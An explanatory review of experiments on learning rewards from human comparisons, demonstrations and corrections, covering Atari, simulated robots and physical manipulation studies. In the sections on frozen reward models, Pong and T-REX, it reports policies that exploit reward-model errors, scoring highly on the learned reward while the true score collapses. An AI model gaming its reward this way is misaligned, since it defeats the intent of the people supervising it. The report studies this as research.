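Many experiments on learning from human judgements use tasks that already have a score, such as a video game or a simulated robot that earns points for walking. The researchers hide the score from the learner and give it to a scripted teacher, a program that compares two clips by adding up the points in each and picking the one with more. The learner receives only these choices. After training, the researchers use the hidden score to measure how well the policy performs, and they can compare it with a policy trained directly on the score.

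Hiding the score takes some care. In the standard version of several simulated walking tasks, the episode stops when the robot falls, so a learner can work out that falling matters without being told. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed these endings and added a penalty to the hidden score, so the learner had to discover the penalty from the comparisons. Atari games display the score on the screen, so in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) covered it with a black background.

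### Comparisons without demonstrations

Christiano and colleagues gave their learner no demonstrations. The policy starts by acting at random, and the system cuts its attempts into clips of one to two seconds. Three reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the answers so far, predict which clip in a pair the teacher will prefer, and the system asks about the pairs on which they disagree most. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the average of the three scores while new clips and answers keep arriving. When fitting the reward models, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, to limit how much a single wrong answer to an obvious question could distort the score.

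On eight simulated robot tasks, a policy trained with 700 scripted comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true score. With 1,400, it performed slightly better, perhaps because the learned score also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to points. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. On Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 scripted comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score, but on Space Invaders and Breakout the policy never matched it.

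Christiano and colleagues then replaced the program with people, mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged walker, where people did better than the program because their instructions told them to prefer a robot standing upright. On most Atari games, human answers did about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse, often matching a scripted run that used 40% fewer labels. By that estimate, 5,500 human comparisons are worth about 3,300 scripted ones. But each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average three or five, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

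The study's best-known result used human judges instead of a scripted teacher. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them after 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. The judges were the researchers themselves, so they knew exactly how the algorithm worked. Nobody had a score for a backflip, so the evidence is a video. The method is meant for tasks like this, but a scripted teacher cannot test it on them because the program needs a score that somebody has already written.

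The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true score. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies.

### Demonstrations in the policy and in the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues started from demonstrations because a policy that begins by acting randomly may never reach the part of a game where it can score. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, or about 12 to 84 minutes of play per game.

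The demonstrations shape the policy directly. The policy is a network that estimates the future score of each available action, and an extra loss pushes the estimate for the demonstrator's action above the estimates for all the others by a fixed margin. The system trains on the demonstrations before the first comparison and keeps them in memory permanently, so the extra loss still applies while the policy practises.

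In some runs the demonstrations also train the reward model. The system pairs each clip from the first batch of attempts with a random demonstration clip and labels the demonstration as better. The first 500 comparisons therefore produce 1,000 additional labels automatically. These labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are hard to find, but hurt in Breakout because the demonstrator had not used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall.

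The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Ibarz and colleagues report in their abstract that demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven games, but in their results section they count eight, all but Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Q\*bert, the shortest schedule with demonstrations beat the full schedule without them. Using a fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, clearly improved performance, and using half worked about as well as using all of them.

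The scores below are for the full schedule with a scripted teacher. The column for both kinds of data includes the automatic labels, and the last column is for a learner given the demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Demonstrations | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Both | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4 | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
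| Breakout | 9 | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 5 | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 5 | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 3 | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 5 | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 5 | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 7 | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

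The policy outscored its demonstrator in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but training on comparisons alone did at least as well in all three games. In the games where demonstrations helped most, the policy scored below the demonstrator, reaching 72% of the demonstrator's score in Private Eye and 9% in Montezuma's Revenge. The experiment shows that demonstrations can get a learner started on tasks where comparisons alone fail, but it has no game where the policy needed both kinds of data to beat the demonstrator. Part of the shortfall comes from the reinforcement learning, since even a learner trained on the true score stayed far below the expert in most games.

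Each run took 50 million steps of practice, or about 39 days of continuous play, and the 6,800 comparisons covered less than 1% of it. The policy was also sensitive to small changes in its input. Ibarz and colleagues once accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the policy's own frames, and the policy's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

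### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new policies without further feedback, which should work if a reward model has learned what the teacher wants. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside their reward models, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted score climbed while the true score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

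The same exploits can appear during normal training, but they tend not to last. When the policy starts to exploit an error in the reward model, the teacher sees clips of the exploit and marks them down, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. This correction requires the teacher to keep giving feedback. In their runs with human annotators, a new batch of clips arrived about every six hours, so a full run needed an annotator on call for around ten days, even though 6,800 answers take only about nine hours.

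### One demonstration and a few chosen questions

Thousands of comparisons are too many for someone teaching a robot at home. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, needs far fewer because it learns only the weights $w$ on a few known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane.

The method begins with every set of weights up to length 1 equally likely. It assumes that a person tends to give demonstrations that score well, and updates its beliefs to

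$$P(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta^D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)\Big), \qquad \lVert w\rVert \le 1,$$

where $\Phi(\xi_i)$ contains the feature totals of demonstration $\xi_i$ and $\beta^D$ is the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. Suppose $\beta^D$ is 1 and one set of weights scores a demonstration a point higher than another set does. That demonstration makes the first set 2.7 times as likely relative to the second, and three such demonstrations make it 20 times as likely. The formula is a shortcut. A full calculation would also consider how highly each set of weights scores all the trajectories the person did not choose.

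Comparisons then narrow these beliefs. After each answer, the method multiplies the probability of every set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer. If two sets of weights predict opposite answers, each with 73% probability, one answer changes their relative probability by a factor of 2.7. Canceling out three misleading demonstrations of the kind just described would therefore take three such answers.

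The choice of question makes a large difference when there are only ten. The 2019 version of DemPref looked for pairs of attempts where, given its current beliefs, both answers were equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues later proved that this rule has an embarrassing best solution, which is to show the person the same attempt twice. They replaced it with the expected gain in information,

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(q \mid Q, b) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big],$$

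where $H$ is uncertainty in bits, $Q$ the question, $q$ the answer and $b$ the current beliefs. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. For two identical attempts both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the plausible weights clearly favour one attempt and the other half clearly favour the other, the gain is a full bit, and the question is also easy to answer. The new rule also tells the robot when to stop. Each question has a cost, such as the person's time, and the robot stops asking when the best remaining question costs more than it is expected to teach.

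Palan and colleagues tested the 2019 version on a driving simulator, a lunar lander and a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones, and repeated each condition eight times. Comparisons alone took the following numbers of questions to reach the same level as one demonstration and then 10 comparisons.

| Task | One demonstration and | No demonstration |
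|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 comparisons | 30 comparisons |
| Lunar lander | 10 comparisons | 35 comparisons |
| Robot arm | 10 comparisons | 20 comparisons |

One demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. Three demonstrations worked better than one on the lander, but on the driving task they did so only during the first ten questions. On the robot arm, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to demonstration quality, because good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm and several poor ones lead the method to assign high confidence to the wrong weights.

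One remedy is a variant called iterated correction, in which the person ranks their own demonstration and two new attempts in each question. Whichever ranks first takes the demonstration's place in the next question. On the lander, 10 of these questions did as well as about 20 ordinary ones when the demonstration was poor, and as well as about 15 when it was good.

These are the smallest counts in this group of experiments, and they depend on favourable conditions. A program gave the answers and also produced the demonstrations, by planning movements that maximised the true score. The features were also the ones the true score used. Weights closer to the true ones do not guarantee better behaviour. Palan and colleagues examined behaviour separately, in a study with people and a physical robot.

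### Ranking the demonstrations

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to collect all the judgements before training starts. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which takes a handful of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward model that gives higher total reward to higher-ranked demonstrations, then trains a policy on that model without further feedback. The hope is that whatever makes a mediocre attempt better than a bad one also makes an excellent attempt better than a mediocre one.

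A ranking of 12 demonstrations contains only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network. T-REX therefore cuts the demonstrations into clips and assumes that, in any pair, the clip from the better demonstration is the better one. This assumption is sometimes wrong, since a good game has uneventful moments, but it provides many more training pairs. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of clips from 12 demonstrations.

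The resulting policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221 against 32, and in Q\*bert 32,346 against 800. But the demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs and were very weak. The expert tester in the study by Ibarz and colleagues averaged 89,210 in Q\*bert. The Q\*bert reward model also predicted the true score poorly, and the policy had found a repeatable trick for earning points that was in none of the demonstrations, rather than extrapolating from their ranking. On Pong the reward model gave higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. On Hero the policy scored zero, against 13,235 for the best demonstration. Hero was also one of the games in which a frozen reward model failed for Ibarz and colleagues, and T-REX always trains on a frozen model.

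Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with rankings from people. They asked online workers which of two demonstrations was better, collected six answers per pair and used the majority answer. Between 12% and 37% of the pairs were still in the wrong order, depending on the game. The policy beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, down from seven with perfect rankings.

D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), removes the human judgements. It clones a policy from unranked demonstrations, runs it with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that the noisier attempts are worse. T-REX then trains a reward model on those rankings. If a simulated robot falls more often as the noise increases, the reward model learns to penalise falling. It learns to ignore anything equally common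 at every noise level. The resulting policies outperformed their demonstrators on both simulated robots and Atari games.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions both steps. It points out that performance in more complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases. For example, a random movement might free a robot stuck against a wall, and D-REX would then rank the better attempt as the worse one. The paper also criticises T-REX and D-REX for training the policy on a fixed reward model, which can fail once the policy reaches situations that were not in the demonstrations. Its own method takes recordings from demonstrators of different ability and infers how skilled each one was, without rankings or added noise.

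### Labels from earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer lessons to learn to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used this idea to reduce the number of comparisons for a new task. They first train a reward model on comparisons from many earlier tasks with an algorithm called model-agnostic meta-learning. Ordinary training would look for a reward model that fits the earlier tasks on average. Meta-learning looks for one that fits each of them well after a small adjustment. With $\psi$ for the settings of the reward model and $\mathcal{D}_i$ for the comparisons from task $i$, it minimises

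$$\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i),\;\mathcal{D}_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $\alpha$ the size of the adjustment. On a new task, the system returns to these starting settings each time a batch of answers arrives and adjusts them to all the answers so far.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks. They allowed 200 scripted comparisons for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. Each was a twentieth of the number that PEBBLE, the leading method at the time, had used. The new method solved almost all of the tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons.

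The twentyfold saving includes only the labels for the new task. Pre-training used 10 earlier tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons in total. Over the six new tasks, the method saved about 93,000 comparisons. If people had to provide every label, it would take about 97 new tasks of this kind to save as many comparisons as pre-training used. In the experiment, a program computed the earlier labels from known scores, so people didn't have to provide them. Some of the clips came from noisy runs of expert programs, so pre-training also used thousands of demonstrations.

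The same paper includes small tests with people, mostly with one experienced user. That user gave 36 to 100 answers per task, in sessions lasting 22 minutes to an hour, and the pre-trained reward model learned better than PEBBLE on most of the tasks. PEBBLE also made real progress on closing a door, which can be done by slamming the arm into it, whereas the pre-trained model had learned from other tasks to encourage grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation and moved them to a physical arm. In reaching tests, the arm stopped about 6 cm from the target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

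### How a person differs from the program

A scripted teacher lets researchers find out why a method fails. If a policy does badly, they can check whether the reward model differs from the true score or the policy has failed to follow a good reward model. With human answers, the cause could also be a labelling mistake or a preference for something the score does not measure. A program can also answer for ten training runs as easily as for one, which matters because results vary widely between runs. The design has lasted for these reasons, and Macuglia and colleagues still used it for BRIDGE in 2025.

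But a program can label far more comparisons than a person could without tiring. PEBBLE used up to 50,000 comparisons on a single task, which would take a person 67 hours at the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues estimate. A program can also tell apart clips that look the same to people. Hejna and Sadigh found that when a system selects the pairs on which its reward models disagree most, the two clips often differ only by a slight change in joint position, so they had to choose more of the pairs at random and let users skip questions. In Q\*bert, human annotators did not notice whether the policy had covered one tile or two, a difference the program always counted.

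The largest difference between a program and a human teacher is that the program judges by the same score that researchers later use for evaluation, while people may have other ideas about the task. Ibarz and colleagues found that human answers worked clearly worse than scripted ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beam Rider. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise deaths, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Annotators also rewarded movement in promising directions to encourage exploration, but this trapped the policy in repetitive behaviour. These answers were deliberate, and mistakes made up another 5–10% of the labels.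 In scripted tests with similar error rates, only performance in Montezuma's Revenge suffered badly.

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to make scripted teachers more realistic. Their benchmark contains one perfect teacher and five that each differ from it in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true score |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so close calls are nearly random |
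| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour |
| Equal | Calls it a tie if the scores are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

They ran PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method ten times with each teacher, on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with budgets of at most 2,000 comparisons for walking and 20,000 for manipulation. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties. On a four-legged walker, skipping and ties worked better than perfect answers. Both methods often did badly with the stochastic teacher and the one that made mistakes. Softening the labels, which Christiano and colleagues had also done to guard against errors, made little difference.

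Other studies found learners more tolerant of errors. T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs on a simulated hopping robot, and in a test with four users Hejna and Sadigh saw performance drop only when fewer than 75% of the answers agreed with the true score. The kind of mistake may explain part of the difference. For T-REX, Brown and colleagues created errors by swapping neighbours in the ranking, so most wrong labels concerned demonstrations of similar quality. The mistake-making teacher in *B-Pref* is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a wrong label on a pair whose scores differ by 4 produces about four times the loss of one on a pair that differs by 0.5, so it distorts the reward model much more. People probably make fewer mistakes on obvious comparisons, which would make this teacher harsher than a real one.

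All six teachers are also unrealistically easy to learn from. Lee and colleagues compute every answer from the true score and then add noise, ties or forgetfulness. Only the myopic teacher has a consistent bias, and even its answers are based on the points that the researchers count. None of the teachers would penalize a death that the game doesn't penalize, as the annotator did in Montezuma's Revenge.

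## Experiments on physical robots

A physical robot has no hidden score to read, so a person has to watch each attempt, decide whether it succeeded and reset the scene. Researchers therefore often run only 5 to 25 test attempts per policy, which leaves its true success rate very uncertain. If a policy succeeds in all five of five attempts, the 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 57% to 100%. Telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time takes about 80 attempts with each. The advantage of physical experiments is that they involve real friction, real sagging cloth and feedback from real people.

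### Peeling with a knife

Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each food, using 50 demonstrations for cucumbers, 150 for apples and 200 for potatoes. Each demonstration was one knife stroke. One potato provided about six strokes, so the potato demonstrations required about 33 potatoes.

Good recordings of cucumber peeling were hard to obtain. When an operator steered the arm with virtual-reality controllers, only two of ten strokes were usable, so 200 usable strokes would take about 1,000 attempts. With a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists, all ten were usable, at 46 seconds each. Guiding the arm by hand took 14 seconds per stroke and also gave ten good peels, but the robot failed every time it replayed them because the recordings did not capture how the arm had yielded to contact under the person's hand.

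The base policy is a diffusion policy cloned from these recordings. Lin and colleagues then froze it and trained a small second network, the residual policy, which adds an adjustment $a^{\text{res}}$ to each movement $a^{\text{base}}$ that the base policy proposes. Its loss at step $t$ is

$$w_t\,\big\lVert a_t^{\text{res}} - (a_t - a_t^{\text{base}})\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a_t^{\text{res}}\rVert^2, \qquad w_t \propto e^{\beta r_t},$$

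where $a_t$ is what the demonstrator did and $r_t$ is the rating for that step. If the base policy would move the blade 2 mm and the demonstrator moved it 3 mm, the network should learn to add 1 mm. With $\beta=2$, a step with a rating of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as a step with a rating of 0. The second term keeps the adjustments small.

All the ratings used in training are of the demonstrator's strokes. The expert did not rate the robot's own attempts until the tests, so the refinement trains the robot to follow the demonstrator's best moments more closely but gives it no information about mistakes that only the robot makes.

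Lin and colleagues compared the base and refined policies over five trials each:

| Produce | Base policy (95% interval) | Refined policy (95% interval) | Average quality, 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 60% (23–88%) | 100% (57–100%) | 3.8, then 7.1 |
| Potato | 80% (38–96%) | 100% (57–100%) | 5.9, then 7.3 |

The gain of "up to 40%" in the abstract is the difference between three and five successful apple peels, out of five attempts each. If two equally good policies had eight successes in ten attempts between them, chance would produce a gap this large 44% of the time. The quality scores are stronger evidence because they also distinguish between successful peels. A score of 4, which the rubric describes as a short, thick peel, is enough for success, while a 7 is a long, thick one. In a separate test, the final policies succeeded in all ten attempts on each of the three kinds of produce,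 with a confidence interval of 72–100%. The cucumber policy already averaged a quality score of 8.5 after 50 demonstrations, and the study reports refinement only for apples and potatoes.

Refinement could also make the robot worse. Lin and colleagues tried ten other versions, and none beat the unrefined policy on either apples or potatoes. Apple success fell to 40% when the reward used only the thickness ratings. It fell to zero when the reward used only the overall ratings, or when training changed the base policy directly instead of adding adjustments. When the base policy used colour images instead of grey ones, potato success dropped from 80% to zero. Each of these figures comes from only five trials. Someone still had to run and judge them all, and the figure of 50–200 demonstrations doesn't include that work.

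The policies also worked on some produce they had not been trained on. Over ten trials each, the cucumber policy succeeded on 50% of zucchini (24–76%), the apple policy on 90% of pears (60–98%) and the potato policy on 80% of daikon radishes (49–94%). Zucchini gave the worst result even though it looks most like the vegetable its policy was trained on. Lin and colleagues suspect that its firmer skin and softer flesh change the forces on the knife. The cucumber policy failed on apples, the apple policy on potatoes and the potato policy on cucumbers. Similar appearance was therefore a poor guide to where a policy would work, and the three successful pairings are only some of those tested.

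### Separate comparisons for separate criteria

An overall rating or comparison forces a person to weigh one merit against another. Suppose one robot picks up toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast. People will disagree about which is better overall, and the same person may answer differently on another day. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people judge each criterion separately. An annotator watches two whole attempts side by side and, for each criterion, such as speed or cleanliness, picks the better attempt or calls a tie.

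The reward model is a pre-trained vision-language model that reads the name of a criterion along with the video, so "speed" and "fast" can share what it learns. For each pair it minimises the Bradley–Terry loss summed over the criteria $l_k$ that the annotator judged:

$$-\sum_k \log\sigma\big(r(\text{better}\mid l_k) - r(\text{worse}\mid l_k)\big).$$

The better attempt can be a different one for each criterion. Training drops the ties.

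The method then scores every recorded attempt on every criterion, writes the scores into the robot's instruction and trains the policy to reproduce the attempt from that instruction. It does not search for behaviour with a high total score. The policy therefore learns from bad attempts too, with scores that show which criteria each one did badly on. When the robot is in use, an engineer writes high scores into the instruction, measured in standard deviations above the average attempt. The policy starts from π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions).

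Torne and colleagues tested each method 20 times on each of four tasks with a physical arm. The demonstrations varied in quality and strategy, and the comparisons also included the robot's own attempts.

| Task | Demonstrations | Robot's attempts | Pairs compared | Criteria | Cloning alone | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 100 | 270 | 325 | 5 | 68% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 148 | 128 | 295 | 5 | 15% | 70% |
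| Fold shorts | 138 | 130 | 239 | 10 | 10% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 0 | 400 | 250 | 3 | 33% | 81% |

The new method averaged 75%, 38 points above the next best, which used behavior cloning on the demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts. The cube task inflates this margin somewhat because its written instruction doesn't specify which of the three bowls to use. Only the scores indicate the right bowl, so a policy without them could hardly do better than choose at random. Excluding that task, the margin over the same method is still 33 points.

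The larger number of labels doesn't explain the gain. The 295 toast pairs yielded 1,477 separate judgements, about five per pair. Torne and colleagues also collected 1,492 overall comparisons for the same task and trained a score-following policy on them. That policy plated the toast 10% of the time, compared with 70% for the policy trained on separate judgements. The gap was smaller on the table task, at 77% against 94%. Annotators produced separate judgements about 1.85 times as fast as overall comparisons, because they could make several after watching the videos once. At five judgements per pair, however, each pair took roughly 2.7 times as long to label as it did with a single overall comparison.

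According to the paper's appendix, annotators wrote their own criteria only for the toast task, using 41 different labels. Despite the name, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three tasks. The gain over overall comparisons was largest on the toast task, but one task is not enough to separate the benefit of free choice from that of having several criteria.

On a simulated task of placing two objects in order, nearly all of the method's benefit came from letting the policy read the scores. With 300 demonstrations and 70 compared pairs, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. A policy that read scores from a single overall criterion succeeded 73–79% of the time, a difference within the uncertainty of three training runs. When Torne and colleagues kept the separate criteria but used the averaged scores only as training weights, success dropped to 18%. The toast result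 suggests that separate criteria matter more when an attempt does well on some criteria and poorly on others.

In another simulated test, the robot had to place a nut quickly on the right one of two pegs, which nobody had demonstrated. The 200 demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right, and annotators judged 100 pairs for speed and for choice of peg. When given high scores for speed and for the right peg as input, the policy succeeded every time and was faster than any right-peg demonstration. It took 27% less time than a cloned policy and 35% less than one trained on the larger set of overall comparisons. The same policy could also switch to the left peg without retraining.

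This is good evidence that feedback can produce behaviour absent from the demonstrations, but the new behaviour only combined fast movement and the right peg, which were both already in the data. The simulated version used exact positions instead of camera images, and its networks were small and not pre-trained, so the result does not depend on a large model's prior knowledge. The study did not test whether a physical robot can combine traits as cleanly.

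### Taking over before the mistake

Corrections show a robot what to do instead, while ratings and comparisons indicate only which behaviour is better. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the operator corrects the robot whenever they see something going wrong, and the robot is then trained to imitate both the corrections and the original demonstrations. The operator chooses which situations to correct, whereas ordinary DAgger's guarantee depends on expert labels for the situations the learner visits.

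When an operator corrects a robot after a mistake, the correction begins with backing out of the mistake. A policy trained on little other data may learn to back out even when nothing is wrong. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* with a method called proactive human-in-the-loop (PHIL). The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds as a trail of coloured points in the real workspace. If the plan looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot carries it out.

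While the operator steers, the policy keeps producing a new plan every half second, which the headset displays. The operator lets go once a plan looks acceptable. PHIL treats each earlier plan from the takeover as rejected and pairs it with what the robot actually did over the following 1.5 seconds, starting from the same physical situation. A five-second takeover can yield about nine pairs without anyone answering a question.

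Training lowers the ordinary imitation loss on the original demonstrations and adds a preference term for each pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)\,]\big),$$

where $A^-$ is the rejected plan, $A^+$ the correction and $\ell$ the policy's imitation loss, which is low for movements the policy is likely to produce. The formula resembles DPO, with the imitation loss in place of log-probabilities and no comparison with the base policy. It shares DPO's weakness of rewarding only the gap between the two.

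Jiang and colleagues collected five correction episodes for each combination of policy, task and number of demonstrations, and each episode could include several takeovers. The tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot on a stove and putting a lemon in a drawer. The diffusion policy was first trained on 3, 6 or 9 demonstrations for the banana task and 10, 20 or 30 for the others. The researchers left out the banana task for X-VLA, a pre-trained vision-language-action model, because it was already nearly perfect at it. Each result comes from 25 trials, and the averages below cover all tasks and numbers of demonstrations.

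| Training | Diffusion policy | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| HG-DAgger | 44.0% | 57.8% |
| Residual policy fitted to corrections | 51.0% | not tested |
| PHIL | 70.3% | 76.9% |

On some tasks, corrections of either kind raised success far more than additional demonstrations did. For X-VLA on the lemon task, going from 10 demonstrations to 30 left success at zero, although the robot completed more of the stages. Adding five correction episodes to the 10 demonstrations raised success to 68% with HG-DAgger and 92% with PHIL. Corrections can be a large share of such a small data set, however, and they made up 22–40% of training frames in the diffusion-policy runs with the fewest demonstrations.

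PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in when the operator takes over and in how training uses the resulting data. Jiang and colleagues measured the effects of these two differences separately, using the diffusion policy and the smallest sets of demonstrations. They also tested a mix of three late correction episodes and two early ones. The success rates, averaged over the four tasks, were as follows, compared with 16% for the base policies.

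| Training loss | Late corrections | Early corrections | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference loss (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Early takeover alone raised average success by 3 points, and the preference loss alone lowered it by 6. Each average covers 100 trials, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Together they raised average success by 17 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Success rose by 20 points on the towel, 28 on the carrot and 20 on the lemon, and did not change on the banana. So the preference loss seems to help only when corrections come early. A pair from a late correction often contrasts two ways of continuing from an error, which may teach the policy little about avoiding the error.

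The results with mixed corrections complicate the case for PHIL. Ordinary cloning on the mixture reached 52%, close to PHIL's 54%, and did better on the lemon, at 60% against 40%. It used no preference loss, though two of the five episodes required the headset. PHIL trained on the same mixture did worse than the uncorrected policy on three of the four tasks and never finished the carrot task. One possible reason is that the two kinds of correction favour different movements in similar situations, and this conflict does more harm to training with a loss that actively suppresses rejected plans than to cloning. Jiang and colleagues did not test mixed cloning with more demonstrations or with X-VLA, so the headline gap of 26 points compares PHIL with a weaker form of HG-DAgger than the mixed version.

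One clear effect of early takeover, regardless of the loss, was fewer unnecessary recovery movements. In a separate test of HG-DAgger policies, with ten successful episodes for each of 12 settings, those trained on late corrections made 214 such movements, compared with 21 for those trained on early corrections. Success rates don't reflect this difference because all of these episodes succeeded, but the extra movements would make the robot take longer to finish.

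### Collecting corrections without the robot

All these methods occupy a robot while a person supervises it. *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the robot during data collection with a handheld gripper that carries a camera and tracks its own position. A person performs the task with the gripper while the current policy predicts actions from the camera images. If the predicted actions differ enough from the person's movement, the person records a new demonstration from that point to the end of the current step.

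To measure the disagreement, the system draws ten plans from the policy, takes their average distance from the human movement, and subtracts half their average distance from one another. For example, if the plans are on average 2 units from the human movement and on average 1 unit from one another, the score is 1.5, above the threshold of 1.2 used in the experiments. Subtracting half the spread stops the system from treating a policy that has learned several valid ways to do the task as wrong.

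A separate model learns to estimate how much each stretch of movement advances the task. For training, the top 30% of the original data and all the new recordings are labeled "good", and the policy learns to act differently depending on the label. During deployment, the policy always receives the "good" label.

The study used 50 original demonstrations for folding a towel and tidying a table and 80 for stacking a cube and placing a stamp. The policies for all four tasks started from π0.5. Each round of training allowed up to 12,000 new video frames for the two long tasks, which is under seven minutes of recording, and 2,500 for the others. After three rounds, the average score for stacking over ten trials rose from 84 to 100 out of 100. Runs with less favourable thresholds ended between 90 and 96, and the score in one of them fell to 72 before recovering. Ordinary extra demonstrations of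 the same length improved performance on the four tasks only slightly.

Han and colleagues compared their method with HG-DAgger on tidying the table, and their method scored about five points higher. The task had ten steps worth ten points each, so the difference is about half a step per attempt, averaged over only ten attempts. The difference in data collection time is much clearer. Recording 12,000 frames took about 15 minutes with the gripper and would take about 83 minutes with HG-DAgger on the robot.

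In principle, the saving has a drawback, because the policy never controls the robot and its mistakes therefore never lead to new situations. The cameras record only the situations the person reaches, so the system can detect disagreement only in those. HG-DAgger still has an advantage if a policy's failures begin with a small drift that takes it somewhere a skilled person would not go. The drawback did not show up in a task with ten separate steps, where it could reasonably be expected, but one task is limited evidence.

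### Practice with success labels

A robot can improve beyond its demonstrations without comparisons. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π∗0.6*, 2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model through practice. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert also takes over, as in HG-DAgger, to show how to avoid or recover from a mistake.

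A label at the end of a five-minute attempt doesn't show which movement was responsible. The method, called RECAP, therefore trains a second model to look at the cameras and predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty if failure seems likely. The advantage of a stretch of behaviour is the progress it made beyond what it cost in time. Suppose the model predicts 100 remaining steps, the robot works for 50 steps, and the model then predicts 30. The robot has saved 20 steps, so its advantage is

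$$-50 + (-30) - (-100) = 20.$$

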